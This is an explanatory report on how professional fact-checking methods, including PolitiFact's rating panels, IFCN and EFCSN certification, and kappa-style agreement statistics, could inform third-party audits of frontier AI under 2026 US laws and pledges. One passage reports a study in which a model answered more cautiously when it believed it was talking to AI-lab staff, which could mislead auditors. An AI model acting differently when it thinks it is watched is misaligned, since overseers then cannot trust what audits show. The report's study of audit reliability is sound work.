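# What professional fact-checking methods offer third-party audits of AI systems

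## What fact-checkers and AI auditors do, and how agreement between raters is measured

Fact-checking means testing a public statement against evidence and publishing a judgment on whether the evidence supports it. Magazines have long checked their own articles before printing them, while political fact-checkers are journalists who check what politicians, officials and social-media users have already said in public. Third-party AI auditors, who work for neither the company that built a system nor its customers, similarly examine the company's claims about its models and safety practices and report whether the evidence supports them. Fact-checkers have argued in public for about two decades about how to reach such judgments consistently. AI auditing is much younger, and auditors have barely begun that discussion. How much they can borrow from fact-checkers is an open question.

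### Fact-checking

The main American fact-checkers differ in origin and in what they check. David Mikkelson started Snopes in 1994 to investigate urban legends, and the site is still known for checking rumours, doctored pictures and viral posts. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania launched FactCheck.org in 2003. The site covers national politics and explains its findings in prose, without a rating. PolitiFact began in 2007 at a Florida newspaper, the St. Petersburg Times, and moved in 2018 to the Poynter Institute, a non-profit journalism school. It rates statements from "True" down to "Pants on Fire". Glenn Kessler wrote The Washington Post's former Fact Checker column from 2011 until he left the paper in 2025. The column rated claims in "Pinocchios".

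A fact-check starts from a claim, a statement specific enough for evidence to prove or disprove. Fact-checkers don't check opinions or most predictions. Suppose a governor says that unemployment in the state has halved since the last election. The checker asks the governor's office for its source, looks up the official series and perhaps calls a labour economist. The checker may find that the figure is right but that the starting month was the worst of a recession. The checker must then decide on a verdict, the published judgment on the claim. Many organisations choose the verdict from a rating scale, a fixed and ordered set of answers.

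Fact-checking is mostly judgement rather than arithmetic. Fact-checkers choose whose claims to check, such as a governor's but not an opponent's, which is called selection. Editors may also disagree about a correct number that leaves a false impression, with one rating it "Half True" and another "Mostly False", so the organisation needs an adjudication rule, such as a vote among editors.

### Third-party AI audits

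*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as verification of a developer's safety and security claims combined with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" systems are general-purpose ones no more than a year behind the state of the art. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power used to train a model. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. Fact-checkers' methods apply most plainly to verification, the part of an audit that resembles fact-checking.

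Fact-checkers work mostly from sources that readers could also consult. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors of AI companies cannot rely on public material, because it rarely discloses the exact conditions of a test, whether its results generalise, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. They want auditors to see model internals, training processes and governance records, and to interview staff. They also want audits to cover the whole company, since a model can do harm even if the company only uses it internally. They propose four assurance levels to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions warrant, because audits differ so much in depth.

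Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. Relying on interviews is a serious obstacle to reproducibility, because a second auditor cannot repeat an interview under the same conditions.

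People often use the word "audit" loosely, for work that is better kept apart from it:

- **Red-teaming** is deliberately probing an AI system for harmful or unwanted behaviour. A red team that gets a model to write working malware has shown that the model can do it. A red team that fails has shown much less, since a more skilled attacker might succeed.
- **Benchmark testing** runs a model through a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score allows comparison between models, but it has no bearing on whether the company follows its own safety policy.
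- A **system card** is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. System cards often cite outside testers, as Brundage and colleagues note, but the developer writes the card.

An auditor can use all of this as evidence. For example, a developer might claim in its system card that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with making weapons. A red team would try to get the model to help anyway, and a benchmark would supply a refusal rate on a standard list of requests. Before giving a verdict on the claim, the auditor must find out which requests the developer used, who decided what counted as a refusal, whether the company tested the version it now sells, and whether earlier runs came out worse. The checker asked the governor's office much the same questions.

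The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes effective assessment as an open technical and policy problem, because it is hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure and experts agree little on which risks are key. Krywko found in September 2026 that there was still no standard for a rigorous AI audit.

### Why the question is pressing in December 2026

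Governments and companies are ordering audits regardless. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord included no dates; those came on 3 December, after SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met the administration's AI task force.

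The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement. By 31 December 2026, the companies are each to set up an in-house team and hire an outside auditor to oversee the safety of their models. By the same date, they are to announce a process for putting technical controls in place, partly to keep models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways. They must set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, which is weaker wording than the rest.

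The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. It is still undecided which claims the auditor will check and against what standard.

According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The act has since inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. In 2026, Illinois, California and Virginia went further and turned to auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Their approaches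 differ greatly, since only Illinois requires any developer to undergo an audit.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that some obligations, including the annual audit, start a year later. The Act requires a large frontier developer to retain an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million and it has a model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The auditor's report must state whether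 the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and set out the methodology. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The Illinois audit comes close to fact-checking. It covers compliance with one section of the act, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Read literally, the act requires the auditor to judge whether the developer's public statements are true. The same section requires a transparency report at each release, though a system card can take its place, and calls for large developers' risk summaries to be machine-readable so that others can verify them more easily. The act leaves the audit method to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but hardly any exist for AI safety claims.

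Two California laws of 9 September 2026 regulate AI auditors rather than developers. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must submit their proposed benchmarks, metrics and methodologies, and once designated they must report yearly on their standards and methods. The law expressly does not require any developer to hire one. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the second law requires the agency to set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody outside the registry may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit. SB 813 defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer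 needs to comply with state law.

Virginia's governor approved House Bill 797 on 8 April 2026, with effect from 1 July, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The bill requires a legislative commission to evaluate whether a framework for verification organisations is feasible, and to report by 1 November 2026 (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). The commission must look into licensing only if it recommends such a framework. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, describes the bill more broadly, as a direction to investigate and recommend legislation for licensing auditors. The commission must also consider whether any "identifiable and measurable metrics" for levels of risk are available.

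### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Inter-rater agreement is how often two raters, working independently, give the same items the same ratings. It can be measured for any procedure that ends in a verdict. If agreement is poor, the verdict depends on who happened to do the rating, and readers should put little weight on it. The test works for editors rating politicians and for red-team graders sorting a model's answers into "safe" and "unsafe". It works just as well when one of the graders is a model judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs.

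The obvious measure is percent agreement, which is the number of items on which the raters match divided by the total number of items. Its weakness is that raters can match by chance. Two raters who label nearly everything "safe" will agree on nearly every item, even if they haven't read any of them.

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now known as Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

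Expected agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random while keeping their own overall proportions of "safe" and "unsafe". The numerator is the agreement they achieved beyond that level, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond it. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals the level expected by chance, and negative when it falls below that level.

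Suppose two raters label 100 model outputs and agree on 90. The table shows two ways in which that can happen.

| | Failures rare | Failures common |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "safe" | 88 | 45 |
| Both say "unsafe" | 2 | 45 |
| Only the first says "unsafe" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says "unsafe" | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected agreement | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.23 | 0.80 |

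In the first column, each rater says "safe" 93 times and "unsafe" 7 times. By chance, both would say "safe" with probability 0.93 × 0.93, or 0.865, and both would say "unsafe" with probability 0.07 × 0.07, or 0.005. Expected agreement is the sum, 0.87. The raters' actual agreement of 0.90 is only 0.03 higher, out of a possible 0.13, so kappa is 0.23. In the second column, each rater uses each label 50 times, so expected agreement is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. Actual agreement is again 0.90, but this is 0.40 above chance, out of a possible 0.50, so kappa is 0.80.

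### Why rare failures depress kappa

AI audits usually resemble the first column. Developers don't release models that produce harmful outputs half the time, so an auditor who samples a model's outputs will find almost all of them harmless. The agreement expected by chance is then close to 1. Raters can exceed it only by a small margin, and each disagreement removes a large part of that margin.

This can happen even when the raters are no less accurate. Two graders might each catch 90% of unsafe outputs and correctly pass 95% of safe ones, making their errors independently. If half the outputs are unsafe, they agree 86% of the time and kappa is 0.72. If only 2% are unsafe, they agree 90% of the time, but kappa falls to 0.23. On a widely used scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, the first result counts as "substantial" agreement and the second as only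 "fair".

Some statisticians treat this as a defect of kappa, and it is one when comparing graders across different samples. But the low kappa also reflects a real problem that percent agreement doesn't show. In the sample with 2 unsafe outputs per 100, each of these graders flags about 7 outputs, of which fewer than 2 are unsafe, so most of the flags are false alarms. In the first column of the table, the two raters agreed on only 2 of the 12 outputs that at least one of them called unsafe. In the second column, they agreed on 45 of 55. Because the purpose of an audit is to find failures, agreement about unsafe outputs matters far more than agreement about harmless ones.

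Kappa is also unstable when unsafe outputs are rare. Moving one output in the first column from "both safe" to "both unsafe" raises kappa from 0.23 to 0.32, while the same change in the second column leaves it at 0.80. Kappa also doesn't show whether one rater is stricter than the other. If the same rater had flagged the output in all ten of the first column's disagreements, that rater would have flagged 12 outputs and the other 2, yet kappa would rise slightly, to 0.26.

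An auditor who reports only kappa or only percentage agreement gives the reader very little information. The full table of counts has just four numbers, and anyone can use it to calculate kappa, percentage agreement and other measures. Adding more suspected failures to the sample also helps, because it gives raters enough cases on which they might disagree, but the resulting kappa no longer applies to the model's ordinary output.

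### More than two raters, and ordered scales

Cohen's formula works for exactly two raters. In 1971, Joseph Fleiss extended the idea to any fixed number of ratings per item. Observed agreement in Fleiss' kappa is the share of rater pairs that agree on each item, averaged over all items. If two of three graders call an output unsafe, one of the three pairs agrees, so the item scores one third. Expected agreement is calculated from everyone's pooled ratings, so the same people don't have to rate every item. This suits a red-teaming exercise in which many graders each see a small part of the material.

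Krippendorff's alpha, which the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff developed from 1970 onwards, is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be calculated even when some graders skip some items, and it includes a correction for small samples. On the first column of the table it gives 0.24, almost the same as kappa, and rare failures affect it in the same way. Krippendorff advised relying on data only where alpha reaches 0.80, with tentative conclusions allowed down to 0.667, though both cut-offs are merely conventions.

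In their basic form, these measures all treat a small disagreement the same as a large one. This matters for a rating scale, where a split between "True" and "False" is much more serious than one between "True" and "Mostly True". Cohen's weighted kappa, introduced in 1968, weights each disagreement by its distance on the scale. Suppose two pairs of raters judge 90 claims as "supported", "partly supported" or "not supported", and each rater uses each verdict 30 times. Both pairs agree on 66 claims. On the other 24, the first pair's verdicts are one step apart, while in the second pair one rater says "supported" and the other "not supported". Plain kappa is 0.60 for both pairs. If a one-step disagreement counts half as much as a two-step one, weighted kappa is 0.70 for the first pair and 0.40 for the second.

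The choice of weights can inflate the agreement figure. Squaring the distances, a common option, barely penalises near misses and raises the first pair's score to 0.80, even though the raters' verdicts are the same. Merging neighbouring verdicts before calculating can have a similar effect. Anyone comparing agreement figures from two studies has to know which statistic each used and how many steps the scale had.

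### Agreement and accuracy

Raters can agree and still be wrong. Two fact-checkers who rely on the same incorrect government table can reach the same wrong verdict, and two graders who follow the same poor instructions can pass the same dangerous AI answers.

The raters in the first column of the table can average at most 95% correct. With only two labels, exactly one rater is wrong each time they disagree, so ten disagreements mean at least ten errors in 200 ratings. Their accuracy could be much lower, because they can also make the same mistake. If 8 of the 88 outputs that both called "safe" were in fact dangerous, percent agreement and kappa would not change, but the raters would have jointly missed at least four times as many failures as they jointly caught. Low agreement is therefore firm evidence of error, while high agreement is only weak evidence that the ratings are correct, and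 weaker still when the raters share training, sources or an employer.

In AI audits, the system being examined can also mislead every rater at once. Krywko reports on an August 2026 study in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and varied who the model believed it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but the model tended to answer more cautiously when it believed the user worked at an AI lab. Graders could agree perfectly about what such transcripts contain and still be wrong about how the model treats ordinary users.

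Accuracy can be measured only when there is a known correct answer to compare a rating with. Auditors sometimes have one, such as a training log that settles a claim about computing power, or a set of planted outputs whose correct labels are known beforehand. Fact-checkers have one when a politician misquotes a published figure. Ratings such as "Half True" or "substantially complied" have no known correct answer, so only agreement between raters can be measured.

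## The written methods of fact-checkers: scales, sources, editors' panels and outside assessment

Readers can't check a rating such as "Half True" against a known correct answer, so they can judge it only by the procedure behind it. Fact-checkers have written their procedures down, and two international networks use outside assessors to test whether members follow them. AI auditors in Illinois must soon follow "generally accepted" standards that hardly exist, so these rulebooks are an obvious place to look for some. Some of the rules leave evidence that any reader can inspect, while others depend on what a few editors say in a meeting.

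The Duke University Reporters' Lab has counted the world's fact-checking projects since 2014. On 1 June 2026 it found 437 active projects in 116 countries (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*). The count peaked at 464 in 2024 and fell to 441 by the end of 2025, a year in which ten projects started and more than 30 stopped. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after Kessler took a buyout in July 2025. The column's rating scale still matters because researchers have used its old verdicts to test whether fact-checkers agree.

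### From claim to verdict at PolitiFact

PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter* describes the whole process, from a politician's remark to a published rating. In one check from May 2020, the facts were simple but the rating was still open to dispute. President Trump had said he was taking the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine against Covid-19. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, told CNN she would rather he didn't, given his age and his weight group, which she described as "morbidly obese, they say". PolitiFact rated her claim about his weight False.

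PolitiFact's reporters look for claims in transcripts, speeches, press releases, broadcasts, social media and readers' emails. They weigh five questions:

- Does the statement rest on a fact that someone can verify?
- Does it seem misleading or sound wrong?
- Is it significant, rather than a slip of the tongue?
- Are other people likely to repeat it?
- Would a typical person hear it and wonder whether it is true?

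Pelosi's remark does well on all five questions. "Morbidly obese" has a medical definition, and people were bound to repeat a remark by the Speaker about the president's weight. The second question leads reporters to choose statements that already look wrong, so PolitiFact's verdicts are not a fair sample of what politicians say. PolitiFact tries to check both main parties, but "without keeping count", and it checks the party in power more often.

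The reporter must then try to contact the speaker. Research usually includes earlier fact-checks, a thorough web search, databases, publications and interviews with various experts. PolitiFact wants original documents, and it does not accept a politician's own account without verifying it. The main document for Pelosi's claim was already public. In February 2019, the White House physician had recorded Trump's height as 6 feet 3 inches and his weight as 243 pounds. This gives a body mass index of about 30.4, just above the threshold of 30 for obesity and far below the 40 that normally defines morbid obesity. A man of that height would have to weigh about 320 pounds to reach 40.

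At PolitiFact, the reporter suggests a rating when handing in the draft. An assigning editor reviews the draft with the reporter, and the two agree on a rating. The assigning editor then takes the draft to two more editors, and all four discuss it. They ask whether the statement is literally true, whether it is open to another reading, whether the speaker has proved it, and how PolitiFact has rated similar statements, a record it calls its "jurisprudence". The three editors then vote, and two votes decide the rating.

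Even in this simple case, an editor could have argued for a milder rating. Trump was obese, if only barely, and PolitiFact's definition of "Mostly False" covers statements with an element of truth. Pelosi had also attributed the description to others. But PolitiFact's rules put the burden of proof on the speaker, and the literal claim was wrong by a wide margin. The written definitions allow either rating, so PolitiFact needs a vote.

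The assigning editor agrees to a rating before the other two editors see the draft. To change it, those two must agree on the same alternative, or one of them must persuade the assigning editor. All three know the proposed rating and discuss it with the reporter who proposed it, so their votes are not independent in the way a measure such as kappa requires. The panel may well catch a reporter's careless mistakes, but its votes can't show how often competent editors would disagree if each rated the same draft alone. The three editors could also each choose a different one of the six ratings, and the rulebook has no tie-breaker for that.

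Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact checkers* draws on several outsiders who have watched PolitiFact's panel at work, including Lucas Graves, a journalism scholar who did fieldwork among fact-checkers for his book *Deciding What's True* (2016). It describes how a lead writer submits an article with a recommended rating to at least three editors. According to Graves, PolitiFact also encourages its writers to seek non-partisan data, often from agencies such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics. When the American Press Institute asked Angie Drobnic Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, how partners across the country reach consistent conclusions, she gave a similar account, beginning with the three-editor vote.

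### What the ratings mean

PolitiFact's six ratings run from accurate to ridiculous:

| Rating | PolitiFact's definition |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarification or additional information |
| Half True | Accurate in part, but omits important details or distorts the context |
| Mostly False | Has some element of truth, but ignores critical facts that would change the impression |
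| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and makes a ridiculous claim |

The scale mixes several kinds of judgement. The line between Mostly True and Half True depends on whether an editor sees the missing material as a clarification or as an important detail. Pants on Fire differs from False only in that the claim is ridiculous, which can't be established from documents. PolitiFact called the fourth rating "Barely True" until 2011, so anyone comparing verdicts from before and after the change has to allow for the new wording.

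The Washington Post rated false or misleading statements from one to four Pinocchios, with four the worst. One Pinocchio meant some shading of the facts, with omissions or exaggerations but no outright falsehood. Two meant significant omissions or exaggerations, perhaps with some factual error. Three meant significant factual error or obvious contradictions, though Kessler also gave three to technically correct statements that were very misleading out of context. Four were for "whoppers". A wholly true statement earned a Geppetto Checkmark. In 2018 Kessler added a Bottomless Pinocchio for claims that had earned three or four Pinocchios and that a politician had repeated at least 20 times.

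The two scales do not match step for step. Holan told Alexios Mantzarlis, writing for Poynter (2017), that Two Pinocchios could correspond to either Half True or Mostly False. Kessler described a "fuzzy line" between Two and Three Pinocchios. Any comparison of the two organisations therefore depends partly on how the researcher matches the steps.

Snopes' labels reflect its work on rumours and pictures. "True" and "False" apply when the primary elements of a claim are demonstrably true or false. "Mostly True" means that the primary elements are true but some lesser details may be wrong, and "Mostly False" means that the primary elements are false but some lesser details may be accurate. "Mixture" is for claims with significant elements of both truth and falsehood. Other labels fall outside the scale from true to false. "Miscaptioned" means that a photograph or video is real but its description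 is misleading, "Misattributed" means that a quotation is credited to the wrong person, and "Outdated" means that later events have made the original rating obsolete.

The most useful Snopes label for an AI auditor is "Unproven", which covers claims that lack enough evidence to establish them as true but that nobody can definitively prove false. PolitiFact has no such rating. It places the burden of proof on the speaker, so an unsupported claim can end up near the bottom of its scale. The difference matters when a developer holds most of the evidence. If a company says its model refused 99% of dangerous requests and won't release the test records, an auditor can say the company has failed to support the figure, but lacks the evidence to call it false.

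PolitiFact also tracks campaign promises, on a separate scale that may be just as relevant to AI auditors. It defines a promise as a verifiable statement about a future action or outcome. Each promise starts as "Not Yet Rated" and may move to "In the Works" or "Stalled". The final ratings are "Promise Kept", "Promise Broken" and "Compromise", the last for officials who achieved something significant but substantially less than they promised. PolitiFact rates only outcomes, not intentions or effort. It changes a rating when circumstances change, for instance if an official keeps a promise and later reverses course.

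Much of what AI companies say about safety is a promise. Some companies told the White House they would hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, for example, and a fact-checker could rate that promise on 1 January 2027. A single true-to-false scale would work badly for such promises because they are not yet true or false when companies make them.

### Whether to rate at all

FactCheck.org publishes its findings in prose, without ratings. Brooks Jackson, the former CNN reporter who started the site, has argued that no objective rule separates one grade of falsehood from the next. An article can also explain details that a two-word rating can't, such as that a figure is correct, that its starting date is misleading and that economists disagree about the cause.

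Most fact-checkers nevertheless use ratings. Mantzarlis, who had run a site that used them, reported that readers enjoy their clarity and that search engines benefit from the structure. He also thought that ratings improve the reporting, because an angry politician forces the reporter to build the strongest possible case. He conceded that the rating may be all that people read, that assigning one is an editorial rather than a scientific method, and that editors' standards may gradually shift without anyone noticing. Kessler and Holan defended ratings as a way into the article rather than a substitute for it, and Holan compared them to critics' ratings of films and restaurants.

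Some newer projects avoid intermediate ratings. Ryan reports that the local newsrooms in the American Gigafact project publish short "fact briefs" that answer a factual question with yes or no. This works only if the newsroom chooses questions that can be answered that way, so part of the judgement moves from deciding the verdict to choosing the question.

A fact-checker who leaves out the rating still makes judgements, such as which headline to use and which facts to stress, and two fact-checkers may make them differently. Their disagreements are hard to count unless both give ratings on the same scale. This is a strong argument for using a fixed scale in AI audits, provided that the auditor publishes the reasoning alongside the rating.

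A common format makes fact-checks easier to compare. Many fact-checkers tag their articles with ClaimReview, a system that the Reporters' Lab developed with Google and fact-checkers. The tags record the statement, the speaker, the date and the rating in a form that software can read. By June 2024 the lab's free dataset covered more than 240,000 claims. AI auditors could adopt a similar system with little effort, adding fields for the model version and the test date.

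### Rules for sources and corrections

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which the Poynter Institute runs, certifies fact-checkers against a common code. IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* contains four rules on sources:

1. The fact-checker identifies the source of all significant evidence and links to it where it is online, so that readers can repeat the work. If naming a source would endanger that person, the fact-checker gives as much detail as is safe.
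2. The fact-checker uses the best available primary sources and explains any use of a secondary one.
3. The fact-checker checks every key element of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one source is relevant to the topic.
4. The fact-checker discloses a source's interests where a reader might reasonably think that they could affect the evidence.

Under its own additional rules, PolitiFact uses on-the-record interviews and publishes a list of sources with every check, although some links lead to paid services. It occasionally cites another outlet's report that relies on unnamed sources, usually because the news is so important, and then notes that it cannot verify the report independently.

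The four rules would need changes to suit AI audits. The exemption in the first covers only a source's personal safety, but an AI auditor would more often withhold evidence to protect trade secrets or to avoid publishing a successful attack that others could use. The exception in the third rule would exempt many claims about a model's training or internal testing, because the developer is the only relevant source for them. A second document from the same company adds little, so an auditor would have to rerun the test or inspect the original logs to get anything like a second source.

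Fact-checkers also have rules for correcting their own mistakes. If an error changes the rating or the general outlook of a check, PolitiFact puts a correction notice at the top, updates the text, and links to an archived copy of the old version. For a smaller factual error, the notice goes at the bottom. PolitiFact corrects spelling mistakes without a notice. It treats updates, such as a speaker's reply after publication that doesn't change the conclusion, separately from corrections. It rates a statement on what was known when the speaker made it, so a later discovery doesn't make the original rating wrong.

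The archived copy is the most valuable part for anyone who wants to repeat the work. An AI company may change a model or revise its system card after an audit is published. Unless the auditor keeps the earlier versions, a later reader can't tell whether the audit was wrong or the model has changed.

IFCN's code requires signatories to publish a corrections or complaints policy and follow it "scrupulously". The policy must explain how they handle major mistakes and state that some complaints may justify no response. Signatories must also tell readers they can complain to IFCN.

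### Who checks the fact-checkers

IFCN's code has 31 criteria, covering eligibility, non-partisanship, sources, funding, methodology and corrections. An outside assessor with relevant expertise checks the applicant against each one, and IFCN's advisory board then reviews the assessment for fairness and consistency. According to the *International Fact-Checking Network Transparency Statement*, the board's independent members do not vote on applications, so its other members decide.

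The process is cheap. In late 2024, IFCN charged applicants a non-refundable $200 and paid its assessors $350, or about $11 per criterion. Applicants who failed more than six criteria had to pay another $100 for a second review. PolitiFact told its assessor in 2020 that it generally published at least two checks every weekday, or about 500 a year. An assessor paid $350 can read only a small part of that output. Assessors also differ in experience. IFCN's *External assessors* lists one person with 47 assessments and several others with one each.

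Signatories have to renew their status. IFCN's *Badge details* (2024) shows that the badge PolitiFact received on 19 January 2024 was valid for one year. To judge how hard the test is to pass, readers would also need to know how many applicants IFCN refuses.

Complaints to IFCN are hard for the public to follow. A reader who commented under the article *As threats grow, fact-checkers double down on standards, IFCN report finds* objected that people complain by email, that IFCN keeps no public record of the complaints, and that outsiders can't tell whether the assessor saw them. The commenter has a point, because when IFCN renewed PolitiFact in 2020, its staff wrote a note that the complaints against PolitiFact were unsubstantiated but didn't describe any of them there.

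There is also an institutional conflict of interest. Poynter owns PolitiFact and runs IFCN, as the assessor noted (Wagner, 2019, *PolitiFact*). Holan, PolitiFact's former editor, is now IFCN's director (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*). IFCN also supports many fact-checkers financially. Of the 137 organisations that answered the question in IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 53.3% had received IFCN support, which included grants, legal aid and travel money. This does not prove that any assessor was lenient, but a body that certifies organisations, funds them and shares an owner with one of them would struggle to show the independence that people usually expect of auditors.

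The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) has a stronger design. Two independent assessors evaluate each organisation "blindly", according to *International networks*, a page on which the British fact-checker Full Fact explains its own certification. This presumably means that neither assessor sees the other's findings. The assessors are journalism professors, researchers and media consultants who know the country in question. The network's governance body makes the final decision and reviews members every two years. New applicants and renewals go through the same process, and the public can complain to the network about a member.

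EFCSN's *Code of Standards* requires members to comply with every standard and link to their approved application from their own websites. EFCSN's *European Code of Standards for Independent Fact-Checking Organisations* also lists optional best practices, which assessors still evaluate. An AI audit standard could separate requirements from optional practices in the same way, so that the minimum can stay strict without discouraging companies from doing more.

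Transparency can expose fact-checkers to attack. In October 2026, media outlets in Albania used financial statements that the fact-checker Faktoje publishes voluntarily to question its funding and independence. EFCSN's *Transparency should not be weaponised* (2026) condemned the articles as a coordinated campaign that took the figures out of context. Faktoje linked the attacks to its work under a partnership with Meta. An AI auditor that publishes its clients and fees can expect similar treatment from people who dislike its findings.

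There appears to be no published figure for how often assessors agree in either network. IFCN normally sends each application to a single assessor, so it could hardly calculate one from ordinary applications. The closest substitute is a pair of consecutive assessments of PolitiFact, which Wagner recommended accepting in 2019 and a different assessor, Laurent Bigot, found compliant in 2020. But IFCN revised its criteria between the two, and favourable verdicts on a famous organisation are little evidence of whether assessors would agree on borderline cases.

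The European network must already have the necessary data, since two people assess every application against the same standards. It should publish the full counts rather than a single percentage. If two assessors each mark 30 of 31 criteria as met, they would agree on about 94% of the criteria by chance alone. Graders of AI outputs agree so often for the same reason when unsafe outputs are rare. Only the criteria that at least one assessor marked as failed would show whether the two apply the same standard.

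### Which rules fact-checkers demonstrably follow

IFCN publishes assessments in full, so outsiders can compare the rules with what an assessor found. Bigot (2020), in *PolitiFact*, went through the criteria with a short remark on each. His only reported correction was minor. PolitiFact had to explain on its website that some complaints may justify no response, and it did so before he finished. His remarks on individual criteria are more revealing than his favourable conclusion:

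| Written rule | Evidence that PolitiFact follows it |
|---|---|
| Publish sources with links | Readers can see them, and Bigot found the links "quite relevant" |
| Use primary sources | It does so "most of the time" |
| Check key elements against more than one source | It checks all key elements, but Bigot gives no number of sources |
| Contact the speaker | It does so where possible, "relatively often" |
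| Explain the choice of claim where possible | It does so "sometimes" |
| Treat all speakers alike | Bigot found no example of unfair treatment |
| Have three editors vote | Outside observers describe the panel, but the checks carry no vote counts |
| Follow earlier rulings | Only PolitiFact's own description |

The evidence is strongest where following a rule leaves a public record. Anyone can open a check, follow its links and see whether a source is a government report or a newspaper story. The evidence is weaker for contact with speakers. PolitiFact promises in its rulebook to contact the speaker, or try to, in every case. Bigot's finding of "relatively often" falls short of that, though he may not have seen the failed attempts. He also supported this finding partly by quoting the rulebook.

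The evidence for the finding on equal treatment is also weak. IFCN asked PolitiFact for ten checks that demonstrated its non-partisanship, and PolitiFact chose five on Democrats and five on Republicans. The Pelosi check was one of them. Nine of the ten were rated Mostly False or worse, and the exception was a Mostly True for Trump. An organisation that favoured one party could easily assemble the same list. A fairer test would draw pairs of similar claims from both parties at random and have someone rate them without knowing who made them.

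IFCN's procedure calls for a random sample when the assessor examines sources and methodology. But Bigot doesn't say in his remarks on those criteria how many checks he read or how many fell short, and "most of the time" could mean 60% or 95%. Because he didn't list the checks in his sample and mark each one against each rule, a second assessor could not repeat the work from his notes and compare the results. The same problem arises when an AI auditor writes that a company "generally" follows its safety policy.

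## Comparisons of verdicts that fact-checkers have published on the same claim

Neither fact-checking network appears to have published how often its assessors agree, but two organisations sometimes check the same claim, and researchers can compare their ratings. In three studies that counted matching verdicts, the organisations agreed on 64% to 70% of the claims both had checked. The researchers still drew very different conclusions, from a "widespread lack of consistency" in Brazil to a "high level of agreement" between Snopes and PolitiFact. Much of the conflict in this research comes from how researchers merge rating scales and how they decide that two claims are the same. Anyone comparing two audits of an AI model would face both problems.

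### How often the ratings match

Chloe Lim's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018) compared 1,178 checks from PolitiFact with 325 from The Washington Post's Fact Checker, all of statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential race. Two raters read the titles and marked statements as overlapping, "murky" (similar) or neither, according to *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), which reused Lim's labels. The raters found 77 overlaps. The two organisations agreed on 49 of them, according to *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025).

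*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) gives the chance-corrected agreement (kappa) in Lim's published article as 0.47. The two organisations gave matching verdicts on 64% of the claims that both had checked, which, with that kappa, implies that chance alone would have produced about 31% agreement. A 2017 draft, based on about 70 shared claims, had a slightly higher kappa of 0.52, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017). In the published version, Lim found that the organisations agreed fairly often on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less often on claims around "Half True" and "Mostly False".

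In a larger study, Lee and colleagues used software to search 11,639 checks from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between January 2016 and August 2022, for claims that both had checked. Lelo (2023), in *Assessing the consistency of fact-checking in political debates*, looked at five Brazilian organisations during the 2022 presidential debates. Debates make a good test because every organisation hears the same statements. Lelo's study covered 600 checks, according to Altuncu and colleagues.

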